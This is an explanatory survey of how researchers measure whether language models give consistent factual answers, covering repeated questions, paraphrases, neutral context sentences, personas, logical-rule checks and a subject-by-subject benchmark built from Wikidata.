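# Measuring how consistent a language model's knowledge is, subject by subject

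## What consistency means for a model's knowledge

A large language model is a program that produces text by estimating what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. It can answer a factual question one way and then answer differently when a user repeats the question a minute later, rewords it, or approaches the same fact from another angle. This happens more in some subjects than in others. Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers agree with one another, whether or not they are true. Researchers measure it by presenting one item (a fact or question) to a model in many forms and comparing the answers. Most of this work concerns what a model answers from its training alone, without web search or supplied documents.

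### Why one question can have several answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An answer is a sequence of tokens, so the model has a probability distribution over the possible answers to any question. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) printed some of these distributions for BERT-large, an early Google model that fills in a missing word. When asked to complete a sentence on the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log probability, −1.8, or about one chance in six each, with Naples just behind. But when asked for the city where Adolphe Adam died, it gave about 60% to Paris, which is correct, and only about 3% to the runner-up, London.

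The answer a user reads depends on how the software picks tokens from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the less probable ones come up. If two answers are almost equally probable, sampling will produce sometimes one and sometimes the other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, the model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

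Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but two answers can still be almost equally likely. Rewording the question shifts the probabilities slightly, which can be enough to change the top answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran 13 models without random sampling on factual and mathematical questions and on paraphrases of them. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case 47% of the sets of equivalent questions drew conflicting answers. The averages changed little because the questions a model got wrong after rewording were largely offset by others it newly got right.

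A model seems to settle much of its choice of answer at the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty token by token in one model, Llama-3.1 8B, and found that it was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply afterwards. They then had models continue from the correct first token. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers longer than one token, whereas a random first token lowered accuracy. This suggests that many errors begin at the first token, but the correct token also gives the model information about the answer, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model already knew the fact. Sok and colleagues ran further tests for that reason.

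### When a model counts as knowing a fact

No one can list what a model knows by inspecting it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) write in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that no one can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge, because a fact the model never states may be absent from its training data or merely hard to retrieve. Researchers therefore infer knowledge from behavior, and the result depends heavily on the rule they use to do so.

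Early work in the field was largely about that rule. Petroni and colleagues asked in 2019 whether language models could be used in place of knowledge bases, which are databases that store facts as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled in the blank in a single sentence. Another sentence might have worked better, so they treated the result as a lower bound. They also tested the models on a sample of facts, using ten different Wikipedia sentences for each, and measured how much the rank of the correct word varied. Later that year, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* inserted negations into the same sentences to see how the completions changed. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) then made agreement between paraphrases the main measure.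 It introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns expressing 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth. A consistent model should fill in the same answer whichever pattern is used. The best model tested, BERT-large, did so for 61.1% of pattern pairs.

ParaRel also showed that "knowing" a fact can be defined in several defensible ways, which give different estimates of how much a model knows. BERT-large gave the correct answer with at least one pattern for 65.7% of the facts, with the standard pattern for 48.1%, and with every pattern for only 29.5%.

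The more recent *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates the lenient reading from the strict one. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it. To know the fact, the model must answer four questions, two in each direction of the relation and each phrased differently, and get each one right in more than half of its gradable attempts. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without working through intermediate reasoning first. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 tries. Consistency scores are therefore best read as measures of how reliably a model produces a fact, and are poor evidence of whether the model has stored it.

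### Consistency, accuracy and calibration

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of consistency. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Consistency in Language Models* and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. For factual knowledge, the most useful definition is the one Elazar and colleagues adopted, under which a model is consistent if its answers do not contradict one another, whether or not they are true.

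Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers Canberra six times and Sydney four times. Its accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is 60%. Its consistency is the share of pairs of answers that match. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on Canberra and 6 on Sydney, so consistency is 21 out of 45, or 47%. If the model instead answered Sydney six times and Canberra four times, accuracy would fall to 40% but consistency would stay at 47%. If it answered Sydney all ten times, accuracy would be 0% and consistency would be 100%.

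Calibration is the match between how confident a model is, or seems, and how often it is right. Measuring it takes more than one question. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark of short factual questions, used two methods. The first asked the model for a percentage confidence alongside its answer. The second asked each question 100 times and treated the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If the most common answer to each of a hundred questions came up 60% of the time, good calibration would mean that about sixty of those answers were correct. If only twenty were correct, the model would be overconfident. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) applies the same idea to five rewordings of a question, using the share of answers that match the final answer as the confidence score. Consistency can therefore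 stand in for confidence, but checking how well it does so requires a list of correct answers.

Disagreement between a model's answers counts against it only if the answers differ in meaning and the question has a single right answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in form, so they agree. BERT-large gave Greece, Turkey and Kosovo as answers for a country bordering Albania, and both Greece and Kosovo are correct. Elazar and colleagues excluded relations with more than one right answer from their consistency score.

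### The four cases

Each item falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the model's answers are right and whether they are stable. The answers in the table come from BERT-large, which Elazar and colleagues tested with three wordings of each fact.

| Case | Fact under test | Answers to three wordings | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | Capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Cardiff |
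| Right and unstable | Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | Amsterdam |
| Wrong and unstable | Developer of iCloud | Microsoft, Google, Sony | Apple |
| Wrong and stable | Creator of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Yahoo |

"Right and unstable" here means right at least once, a generous standard. For the maker of a car called the Nissan Livina Geniss, the same model answered Nissan once and Renault twice, so a majority vote would have returned the wrong company. Testing more wordings can only add to the items counted as right, because each wording gives the model another chance to answer correctly and later mistakes don't remove an item. Kim and colleagues make this point about their own labels, which settled after about ten paraphrases.

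The vocabulary for these cases is not settled, and two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, define "confabulation" differently. Kim and colleagues use it for a confident answer that is wrong under every rewording, which would cover both the iCloud and the Yahoo! Messenger rows. Two years earlier, Farquhar and colleagues used it for errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they treated consistently wrong answers as a separate problem.

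Stable wrong answers are a problem because a test that only compares a model's answers with each other can't distinguish them from stable right ones. If we replace each distinct answer in the table with a letter, the rows for Wales and Yahoo! Messenger both become AAA. The two unstable rows both become ABC, but those contradictions at least show that something is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, base their whole method on the fact that a contradiction proves at least one answer is wrong, although it doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right or wrong. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject of the question and always returns the most common answer for the relation, and it was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*,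 call a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample a self-consistent error. They observe that methods based on agreement between samples miss such errors by construction, because they treat consistency as correctness.

### Tests, maps and the missing answer key

Consistency can be tested in three ways. The most direct is to ask the model the same question again, verbatim, reworded or in a new context. The second is to ask logically related questions and check that the answers fit together. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. The third is to have the model judge its own output. For example, it names a kind of surgeon and is then asked whether its answer is a kind of surgeon.

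A consistency map is a table or chart of the resulting scores, with one score for each model in each subject area. A subject area, or domain, is a group of questions that researchers treat as one field, such as law or music genres. ParaRel already showed why it is useful to split scores this way. BERT-large was 92% consistent on which city is the capital of a place but 44% consistent on who owns what, a difference that can't be seen in its overall score of 61.1%.

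The likely users of subject-by-subject scores are people who have to decide where to rely on a model. An average over all subjects is of little use to a law firm if the model is consistent on geography but not on case law. Novikova and colleagues name medicine, law and finance as fields where conflicting answers are especially harmful, because people act on them. A developer could use the same scores to decide which subjects need more training data or a search tool.

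Such a map needs no answer key. An accuracy table requires someone to establish the correct answer to every question, which is slow and expensive in specialist fields and sometimes impossible. Fluri and colleagues chose chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments for their tests because the correct decision in each case is hard to establish. To test consistency, researchers need to know only that two questions should have the same answer, or that one answer constrains another, so they can cover many subjects more easily. However, a high score may reflect either sound knowledge or a settled mistake (the wrong and stable case), although a low score is good evidence of error somewhere in the subject.

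### Two confusions of terms

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a technique for improving a model's answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model work through each problem many times, sampling a different line of reasoning each time, and took the most common answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The technique relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do. It uses agreement only to select an answer, so the result doesn't show the disagreement that a consistency test would record.

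"Internal consistency" has at least two other meanings. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to a model's internal activations and choice of tokens as well as its finished responses. In psychological testing, the term is much older and describes a test. A questionnaire has high internal consistency if its questions correlate with each other across many respondents, so that people who score high on one tend to score high on the rest. This is evidence that the questions measure something in common, but it doesn't show that any one respondent would give the same answer twice.

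## Asking the same question again, reworded or in a new context

The most direct way to test consistency is to ask for the same fact repeatedly. A researcher can send the same prompt each time, reword the question, put other text before it, or change the description of who is asking. Larger changes can reveal inconsistency that smaller ones miss, but they also make it harder to be sure that the correct answer has stayed the same.

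### Identical repeats

Suppose a model answers one question ten times, naming one person seven times, a second twice and a third once. The pairwise agreement rate, the measure used in the Canberra example, is (21 + 1)/45, or 49%.

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. If p is the share of answers that give a particular name, entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the names:

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

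Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. A value of 0.80 is equivalent to a choice among about 2.2 equally likely answers. Entropy is more sensitive than pairwise agreement to rare answers. If the three minority answers had each named a different person, agreement would have fallen only to 47%, but entropy would have risen to 0.94.

Both measures require deciding which answers mean the same thing. On multiple-choice questions, a program only has to compare letters. For free text, Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if a language model or a specialized classifier judges that each entails the other. They call the entropy over these clusters semantic entropy. Their main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A discrete version counts answers, as in the example above, so it also works for models whose probabilities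 aren't available.

Grouping answers by meaning made the score considerably better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy over ten answers reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wordings. The grouping can fail when correct answers differ in detail. When they asked Llama 2 when BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year. The method groups answers only if each entails the other, and the year doesn't entail the full date, so it split the answers and flagged a correct response as unreliable.

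Sampling temperature affects all of these scores without changing what the model has learned. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's original probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. Two independent samples will match 68% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and samples match 89% of the time. At a temperature of 2, they become 67% and 33%, and the match rate is 56%.

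Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured this effect on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They asked every question ten times at each of three temperatures and counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched. (The 7–2–1 question above would fail.) For Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model, the share of consistently answered questions fell from 79% at a temperature of 0.3 to 62% at 0.7 and 50% at 1.0. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it fell only from 98% to 94%. Average accuracy fell by only about three percentage points for the small model and did not fall for the large one. Likewise, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in four newer open models and found that the share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point.

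A consistency score therefore means little unless the temperature is known, and that can be hard to establish with current models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) set the temperature to zero on every call in a study of models sitting an economics exam. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't accept the setting. OpenAI's own interface rejected the request, but the intermediary service OpenRouter accepted it and returned a normal answer, sampled at the model's internal default. A researcher using such a service could report a temperature that the model never used. Even models that do accept a temperature of zero can give varying answers. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), Mistral Large had consistency rates of 0.973 on one task and 0.911 on another at a temperature of zero, compared with 0.828 and 0.611 at 1.5.

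Repeats also need to come from separate sessions. A model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so a second answer in the same chat depends partly on the first. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested an extreme case by repeating 46 questions that Llama 3.2 3B had answered correctly before accepting a user's false correction. The model was right in 16 cases with the full conversation still in the prompt, and in 42 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment came before the repeat. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tested showed no statistically reliable difference, so the size of the problem depends on the model. Even in separate sessions, answers may falsely agree because a commercial provider may store a reply and return it again. Pinhanez and colleagues ran open models themselves partly for that reason.

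### Paraphrases

Paraphrase tests look for answers that survive identical repeats but change when the wording does. ParaRel used fixed sentence patterns for this, but researchers now usually have a language model write the rewordings and a second model check that each one still asks the same thing. (A rewording that changes the meaning produces a false alarm.)

It can be hard to reword a question substantially without changing its meaning. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several models paraphrase the questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether the meaning was preserved. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 99% of the time, but many of its paraphrases were close to copies, and their diversity averaged 0.48 (higher is more varied). The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but kept the meaning only 65% of the time.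 DeepSeek-V3 did well on both, at 96% and 0.88, although it was judging its own paraphrases. A consistency score based on near-copies will look better than one based on real rewordings, even if every paraphrase is valid.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. They tested other models only on questions those models had answered correctly in the original wording, and measured how often rewording made the answer wrong. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 got 9.9% of these questions wrong after one rewording. With five rewordings of each question, it answered at least one version wrong for 26.0% of the questions. The corresponding figures were 38.1% and 50.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and 40.1% and 86.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-5's error rates were lower on TruthfulQA, at 6.2% and 14.6%.

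The GPT-5 figures suggest that failures are concentrated in particular questions. If each rewording had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, about 41% of questions would have at least one error across five rewordings, well above the observed 26%. The model seems to get some facts right under almost any wording and others only under some wordings. This is encouraging for scoring individual items, because it means that sensitivity to wording is partly a property of the item and not just noise.

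These percentages are higher than an ordinary user would encounter, since Yu and colleagues trained the paraphrases to cause errors. They also leave out the wrong answers that rewording corrected. Some of the correct answers that were lost might also have been lost if the original question had been asked again, so a paraphrase test needs identical repeats as a baseline. If a model answers consistently on repeats but fails after a valid rewording, the wording has influenced its answer. Even then, the test doesn't show whether the model knew the fact or made a lucky guess the first time.

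In *Assessing Factual Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) introduced MONITOR, an earlier score based on the probabilities a model assigns to answers. To test whether a model knows that the village of Cunter is in Switzerland, they first put the correct answer in front of the question and recorded the probability of "Switzerland". They then asked the question in several wordings without this help, and again with a misleading word such as "England" in front. The score, for which lower is better, combines the average changes in probability under both conditions and divides the result by the average probability of the correct answer in the helped version.

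The MONITOR study covered 12 open models of up to 30 billion parameters and 20 sets of facts with one relation each. Models with lower MONITOR scores tended to be more accurate (the correlation was −0.85), but the scores could also distinguish models with similar accuracy. On official languages, BLOOMZ-3b and Vicuna-7b were both about 51% accurate, yet they scored 0.570 and 0.432, because Vicuna gave the right answers higher probabilities. Scores also differed by subject within one model. The best model overall scored 0.180 on who developed a product and 0.522 on who employed a person. MONITOR's use for mapping is limited because it requires a list of correct answers and access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

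On one set of questions about which country a place is in, Vicuna-7b's accuracy fell from 83% to 17% when the name of a wrong country came first. Such a result reflects both weak knowledge of the fact and a tendency to follow hints. To isolate weak knowledge, a test needs surrounding text that contains no hints.

### A neutral sentence before the question

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, developed such a test, called Cross-Contextual Consistency or C3. It leaves the question intact and adds a short sentence in front of it, on the same topic but with no bearing on the answer. For example, a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 might follow a remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their career. The procedure has four steps:

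1. Have a language model write a set of neutral sentences for the question.
2. Draw 30 answers to the original question at a temperature of 1.
3. Draw 30 more answers with neutral sentences in front of the question.
4. Measure how far the second set of answers has shifted from the first.

The distance measure in the last step is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For short answers it needs only a judgment of whether two answers are the same, scored as 1 or 0. It takes the average match between answers within the first set, adds the average match within the second, and subtracts twice the average match between the two sets. If the neutral sentences make no difference, answers match across the sets as often as they do within them, and the terms cancel. If every original answer is the same and every new answer is the same but different from the original, the result reaches its maximum of 2. The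 score is

C3 = 1 − ½ MMD²

so 1 means no shift and 0 means a complete one.

For short answers, MMD² is approximately the sum of the squared changes in each answer's share. If neutral sentences change the split in the earlier question from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the squared changes are 0.09, 0.09 and 0, so C3 is 1 − ½(0.18), or 0.91. The score looks high even though the most common answer has changed, so C3 is more useful for ranking questions than as a percentage. A more basic weakness is that if the answers split 70–20–10 both with and without the neutral sentences, C3 is close to 1 even though the model contradicts itself about half the time. Wu and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a sign of high credibility, which doesn't follow in that case.

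They also tried a simpler formula that does penalize scattered answers, the average match between the two sets. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, its AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.823 for the standard version. The choice of formula mattered little there, perhaps because questions with scattered answers also tend to be the ones whose answers shift.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the neutral sentences, at 5 to 15 words each, and discarded any that were too similar to one already in the set. A separate model placed about 96% of them in the intended broad field. To check whether the sentences gave away or obscured answers, the researchers compared how many high school statistics questions 26 models answered correctly with and without them. The differences centered on zero, so a systematic hint is unlikely on that benchmark, although individual sentences could still help or mislead.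 The exact sentences seem not to matter much, since random text from the web still gave an AUROC of 0.801 on SimpleQA.

The main experiment compared C3 with three alternatives on 16 models and six benchmarks. The first, plain repeats, measured pairwise agreement between answers to the unchanged question. The second, paraphrases, measured the same agreement across rewordings of the question. The third, stated confidence, was a number from 0 to 100 that the model gave with its answer. Wu and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got it right at least half the time. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 16 models.

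| Questions | C3 | Plain repeats | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
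| High school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

For a map of subjects, the differences between subjects matter more than the differences between methods. C3 beat plain repeats by 0.015 to 0.079, but its own AUROC ranged from 0.917 on arithmetic word problems to 0.597 on high school statistics. In arithmetic, if the model's answer to a question was stable, it was very likely a question the model usually got right, but in statistics, stability was only slightly better than chance at identifying such questions. The model's answers can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust in two subjects with the same consistency score.

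Subject matter is probably not the only cause. The two benchmarks at the bottom are both multiple choice, with four or five options, so guesses can match by chance more easily than in free text. Wu and colleagues also found a cluster of statistics questions on which models were consistently wrong. Results varied by model too. On the statistics questions alone, C3's AUROC ranged from 0.493 for GPT-4.1 nano, no better than chance, to 0.793 for Llama 3.1 405B. C3 didn't always outperform plain repeats, which reached 0.762 for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.742 for C3.

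In the model-by-model results for arithmetic, the AUROC for paraphrases is exactly 0.020 below the one for plain repeats in all 16 models. Separate measurements are very unlikely to produce such a regular gap, so the table is weak evidence that paraphrases work less well than repeats. Wu and colleagues also report that C3 matched accuracy more closely in absolute terms on most benchmarks. That comparison depends on how each score is scaled from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the questions.

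They also sorted individual questions into four groups by accuracy and C3, averaged over the 16 models. Programming had a noticeable group of "brittle" questions, which models usually got right, though their answers shifted. They suggest that models may have memorized the solutions to some of these. Most SimpleQA questions were "unlearned", with low accuracy and low C3. The boundaries between the groups are the median scores across all six benchmarks, so a question could move to another group with a different mix of benchmarks.

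### A different person asking

The last change is to the person who appears to be asking. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different facts to different kinds of people. They drew 100 personas from a synthetic dataset based on US census statistics, with details such as age, sex and occupation. In each prompt, one persona described itself and then asked for five facts about a topic, with sources. With 15 topics and 19 models, this made 28,500 queries.

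To score the responses, they converted each one into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then averaged the cosine similarity between embeddings over pairs of personas. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A score of 1 would mean the embeddings were identical.

The job market had the lowest average score, 0.787, and all 19 models scored lower on it than their own averages across topics. Vaccines followed at 0.851 and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict at 0.861. Leaders of the G7 countries had the highest score, 0.895. The other eleven topics, including the death penalty, climate change, abortion and tariffs, scored between 0.866 and 0.885. Averaged over topics, the models ranged from 0.790 for Mixtral-8x7B to 0.907 for Grok-3.

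Banyas and colleagues suggest that models are less consistent on contested and fast-changing subjects, but the job market result may have a simpler explanation. The prompt asks for any five facts, and there are many true ones, so two responses can have nothing in common without contradicting each other. A nurse and a truck driver may also reasonably want different facts. Their example of a contradiction is debatable too. Gemma 3 4B's response to one persona described older workers' participation in the labor force as rising steadily, while its response to another said that participation had fallen during the pandemic and was now recovering.

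The study also lacks a control for randomness. Banyas and colleagues left the temperature at its default setting and report no repeat runs with the same persona or without a persona, so some of the variation may be random. C3 corrects for this by subtracting the variation within each condition from the variation between conditions, and a persona test could do the same.

Similarity scores can overstate or understate a model's consistency. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score in the study, 0.955 on powerful militaries, but it began every response with the same statement about the United States, which raises the similarity of whole responses whatever follows. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 0.679 on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but 13 of its 100 responses were error messages. Banyas and colleagues list the maximum possible number of pairs for this model, which suggests that they compared the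 error messages as if they were answers. The low score may therefore be due more to failed queries than to differences in the facts the model gave.

For mapping what a model knows, the ConsistencyAI scores are best read as a measure of how much the model varies its choice of material, and are weak evidence about whether it contradicts itself. A sharper test would use a question with one right answer, such as the current unemployment rate, and compare the figures across personas.

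### Cost and blind spots

The number of answers needed varies widely between tests. A map of 50 subjects with 200 questions each would take 100,000 answers per model with ten identical repeats, and 600,000 with C3. C3 also needs the neutral sentences, but these are quick to generate. An open model wrote 6,000 of them, enough for 200 questions, in 32 minutes on one graphics processor. Comparing the answers takes more work. C3's 60 answers per question form 1,770 pairs, and for free text a language model may have to judge whether the two answers in each pair mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues needed tens of millions of such judgments in their study.

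Pinhanez and colleagues point out that a test requiring nine of ten answers to match can sometimes stop after three, because if those three all differ, the question has already failed.

| Test | Answers per question in the studies above | Instability it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | 10 | Answers that depend on the wording of the question |
| Paraphrases | 1 to 5 rewordings, plus the original | Answers that change only when other text surrounds the question |
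| Neutral sentence (C3) | 60 | Answers that are scattered to the same degree in both conditions |
| Personas | 100 per topic | Conflicting details within otherwise similar text |

All four tests also compare answers to the same question, so they can't detect a conflict between answers to different questions. A model might always give a scientist's birth year as 1920 and always give her age as 25 when she won a prize in 1950. It would get a perfect score on both questions, although the two answers can't both be true.

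## Checking whether related answers fit together

To catch conflicts like the one between the scientist's birth year and her age, researchers ask different questions whose answers constrain one another. These are the main rules they use.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Negation | If Madrid is the capital of Spain, it can't be an answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| Contraposition | If all birds can fly, anything that can't fly is not a bird. |
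| Reversal | If Paris is the capital of France, France is the country whose capital is Paris. |
| Transitivity | If a pediatric surgeon is a surgeon and a surgeon is a medical specialist, a pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist. |
| Strict inclusion | If some surgeons are not pediatric surgeons, "surgeon" is not a kind of pediatric surgeon. |
| Inheritance of properties | If all medical specialists need board certification, so do surgeons. |
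| Nesting of quantities | A genus of birds can't contain more species than the family it belongs to. |

### What a broken rule proves

When answers break a valid rule, at least one of them is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. For example, a model might accept that a pediatric surgeon is a surgeon and that a surgeon is a medical specialist, but deny that a pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist. Changing any one of the three answers would remove the contradiction.

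Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing and use it when correct outputs are too hard to establish. *LGMT* (2026) gives an example based on contraposition. A model judges whether an argument is valid when it starts from the premise "all birds can fly", and again when the premise is "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The two premises are equivalent, so if the verdicts differ, one is wrong. The check works even though both premises are false, since penguins are birds that can't fly.

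*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared such tests with an answer key. About 21% of the groups of related inputs broke a rule. In roughly half of those, the original answer was correct, so the error was in a follow-up answer or in the test. Another 27% of groups had a wrong original answer but broke no rule. The tests therefore caught only about 10 of every 37 wrong original answers.

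### Failures of wording and recall

A model can also break a rule because it mishandles the wording of a question, even if its knowledge is sound. This often happens with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" and similar expressions into questions from six benchmarks. Models gave the same answer to the negated version of 37% to 71% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. The figure was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

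These models were probably sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. They traced this to the internal workings of four open models, where "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative such as Paris. The model still gives the original answer if its support is strong enough. A map based on negated questions could therefore give its worst scores to the subjects a model knows best.

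Logical rewrites can cause similar errors. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four rewrites of each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. If the rewrites had been no harder and errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 95%. The model correctly answered 98.7% of rewrites in the passive voice, 84.6% of double negations and 72.4% of contrapositives. The reasoning model o4-mini got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions. Gu and Chen call this measure consistency, but it is closer to accuracy under rewriting because it requires every answer to be correct.

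Their results for the larger GPT-5.4 show that the treatment of abstentions matters too. With more reasoning, its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions. That reply is an error in a logic puzzle that contains all the necessary information, but on a factual question it may only mean that the model doesn't know, and it doesn't contradict a "yes" elsewhere.

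A reversal test of consistency should count only conflicting answers, because failing to recall a fact is not the same as contradicting it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, however, nine models did better on the reversed questions and four did about equally well in both directions. The models could recognize the link in both directions but sometimes couldn't produce it in one.

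The reversed question must also be a true inverse of the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names in a statement doesn't always produce a true inverse. For example, Dante was born in Florence, but "Who was born in Florence?" has many correct answers.

### Rules that are easy to satisfy by chance

Some rules are much easier to satisfy by luck than others. If a model answered yes or no by tossing a coin, its answers to two wordings of a question would conflict half the time. Transitivity involves three answers, and only one of the eight possible combinations (yes, yes, no) breaks it, so the same model would break that rule 12.5% of the time.

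Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this with the formula

ρ = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

where S is the probability that the model satisfies the rule and S₀ is the share of all true–false combinations that satisfy it. A score of 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. If a model satisfies a rule 90% of the time, its score is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.8, for agreement between two wordings. For transitivity, it is (0.9 − 0.875)/0.125, or only 0.2.

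Richardson and colleagues calculate S from the probabilities a model assigns to words, so the model doesn't have to answer questions. For example, "alcohol" should be a plausible ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and an implausible one if "not" is removed. The models they tested did poorly on such rules, and larger models satisfied some of them less often than smaller ones. The coin toss is a convenient baseline, but it isn't always fair, because a model that answers yes to everything never breaks transitivity.

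### The IBM map of eight subjects

Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, used several of these rules to map eight subjects. The researchers, all at IBM, tested 11 open models from the DeepSeek, Llama, Granite and Mistral families. They took their facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, which is a database of facts stored as links between things, such as "cardiac surgeon is a kind of surgeon". Their procedure had five steps:

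1. Choose a broad concept for each subject, such as medical occupations, along with one property and 10 to 20 specific concepts.
2. Download the part of Wikidata's hierarchy that connects them.
3. Derive the links that follow by transitivity and inheritance, and pair up concepts that have no link to serve as false statements.
4. Have language models write equivalent yes-or-no questions for each kind of link, and keep the wordings that several models accept as equivalent.
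5. Group the questions into clusters in which every answer should be the same.

They chose wordings separately for each subject because a wording that is natural in one can be nonsense in another. For example, "Is every orthopedic surgeon a surgeon?" makes sense, but "Is every algebra a mathematics?" does not. The finished benchmark had over 6,000 derivable links and about 30,000 queries.

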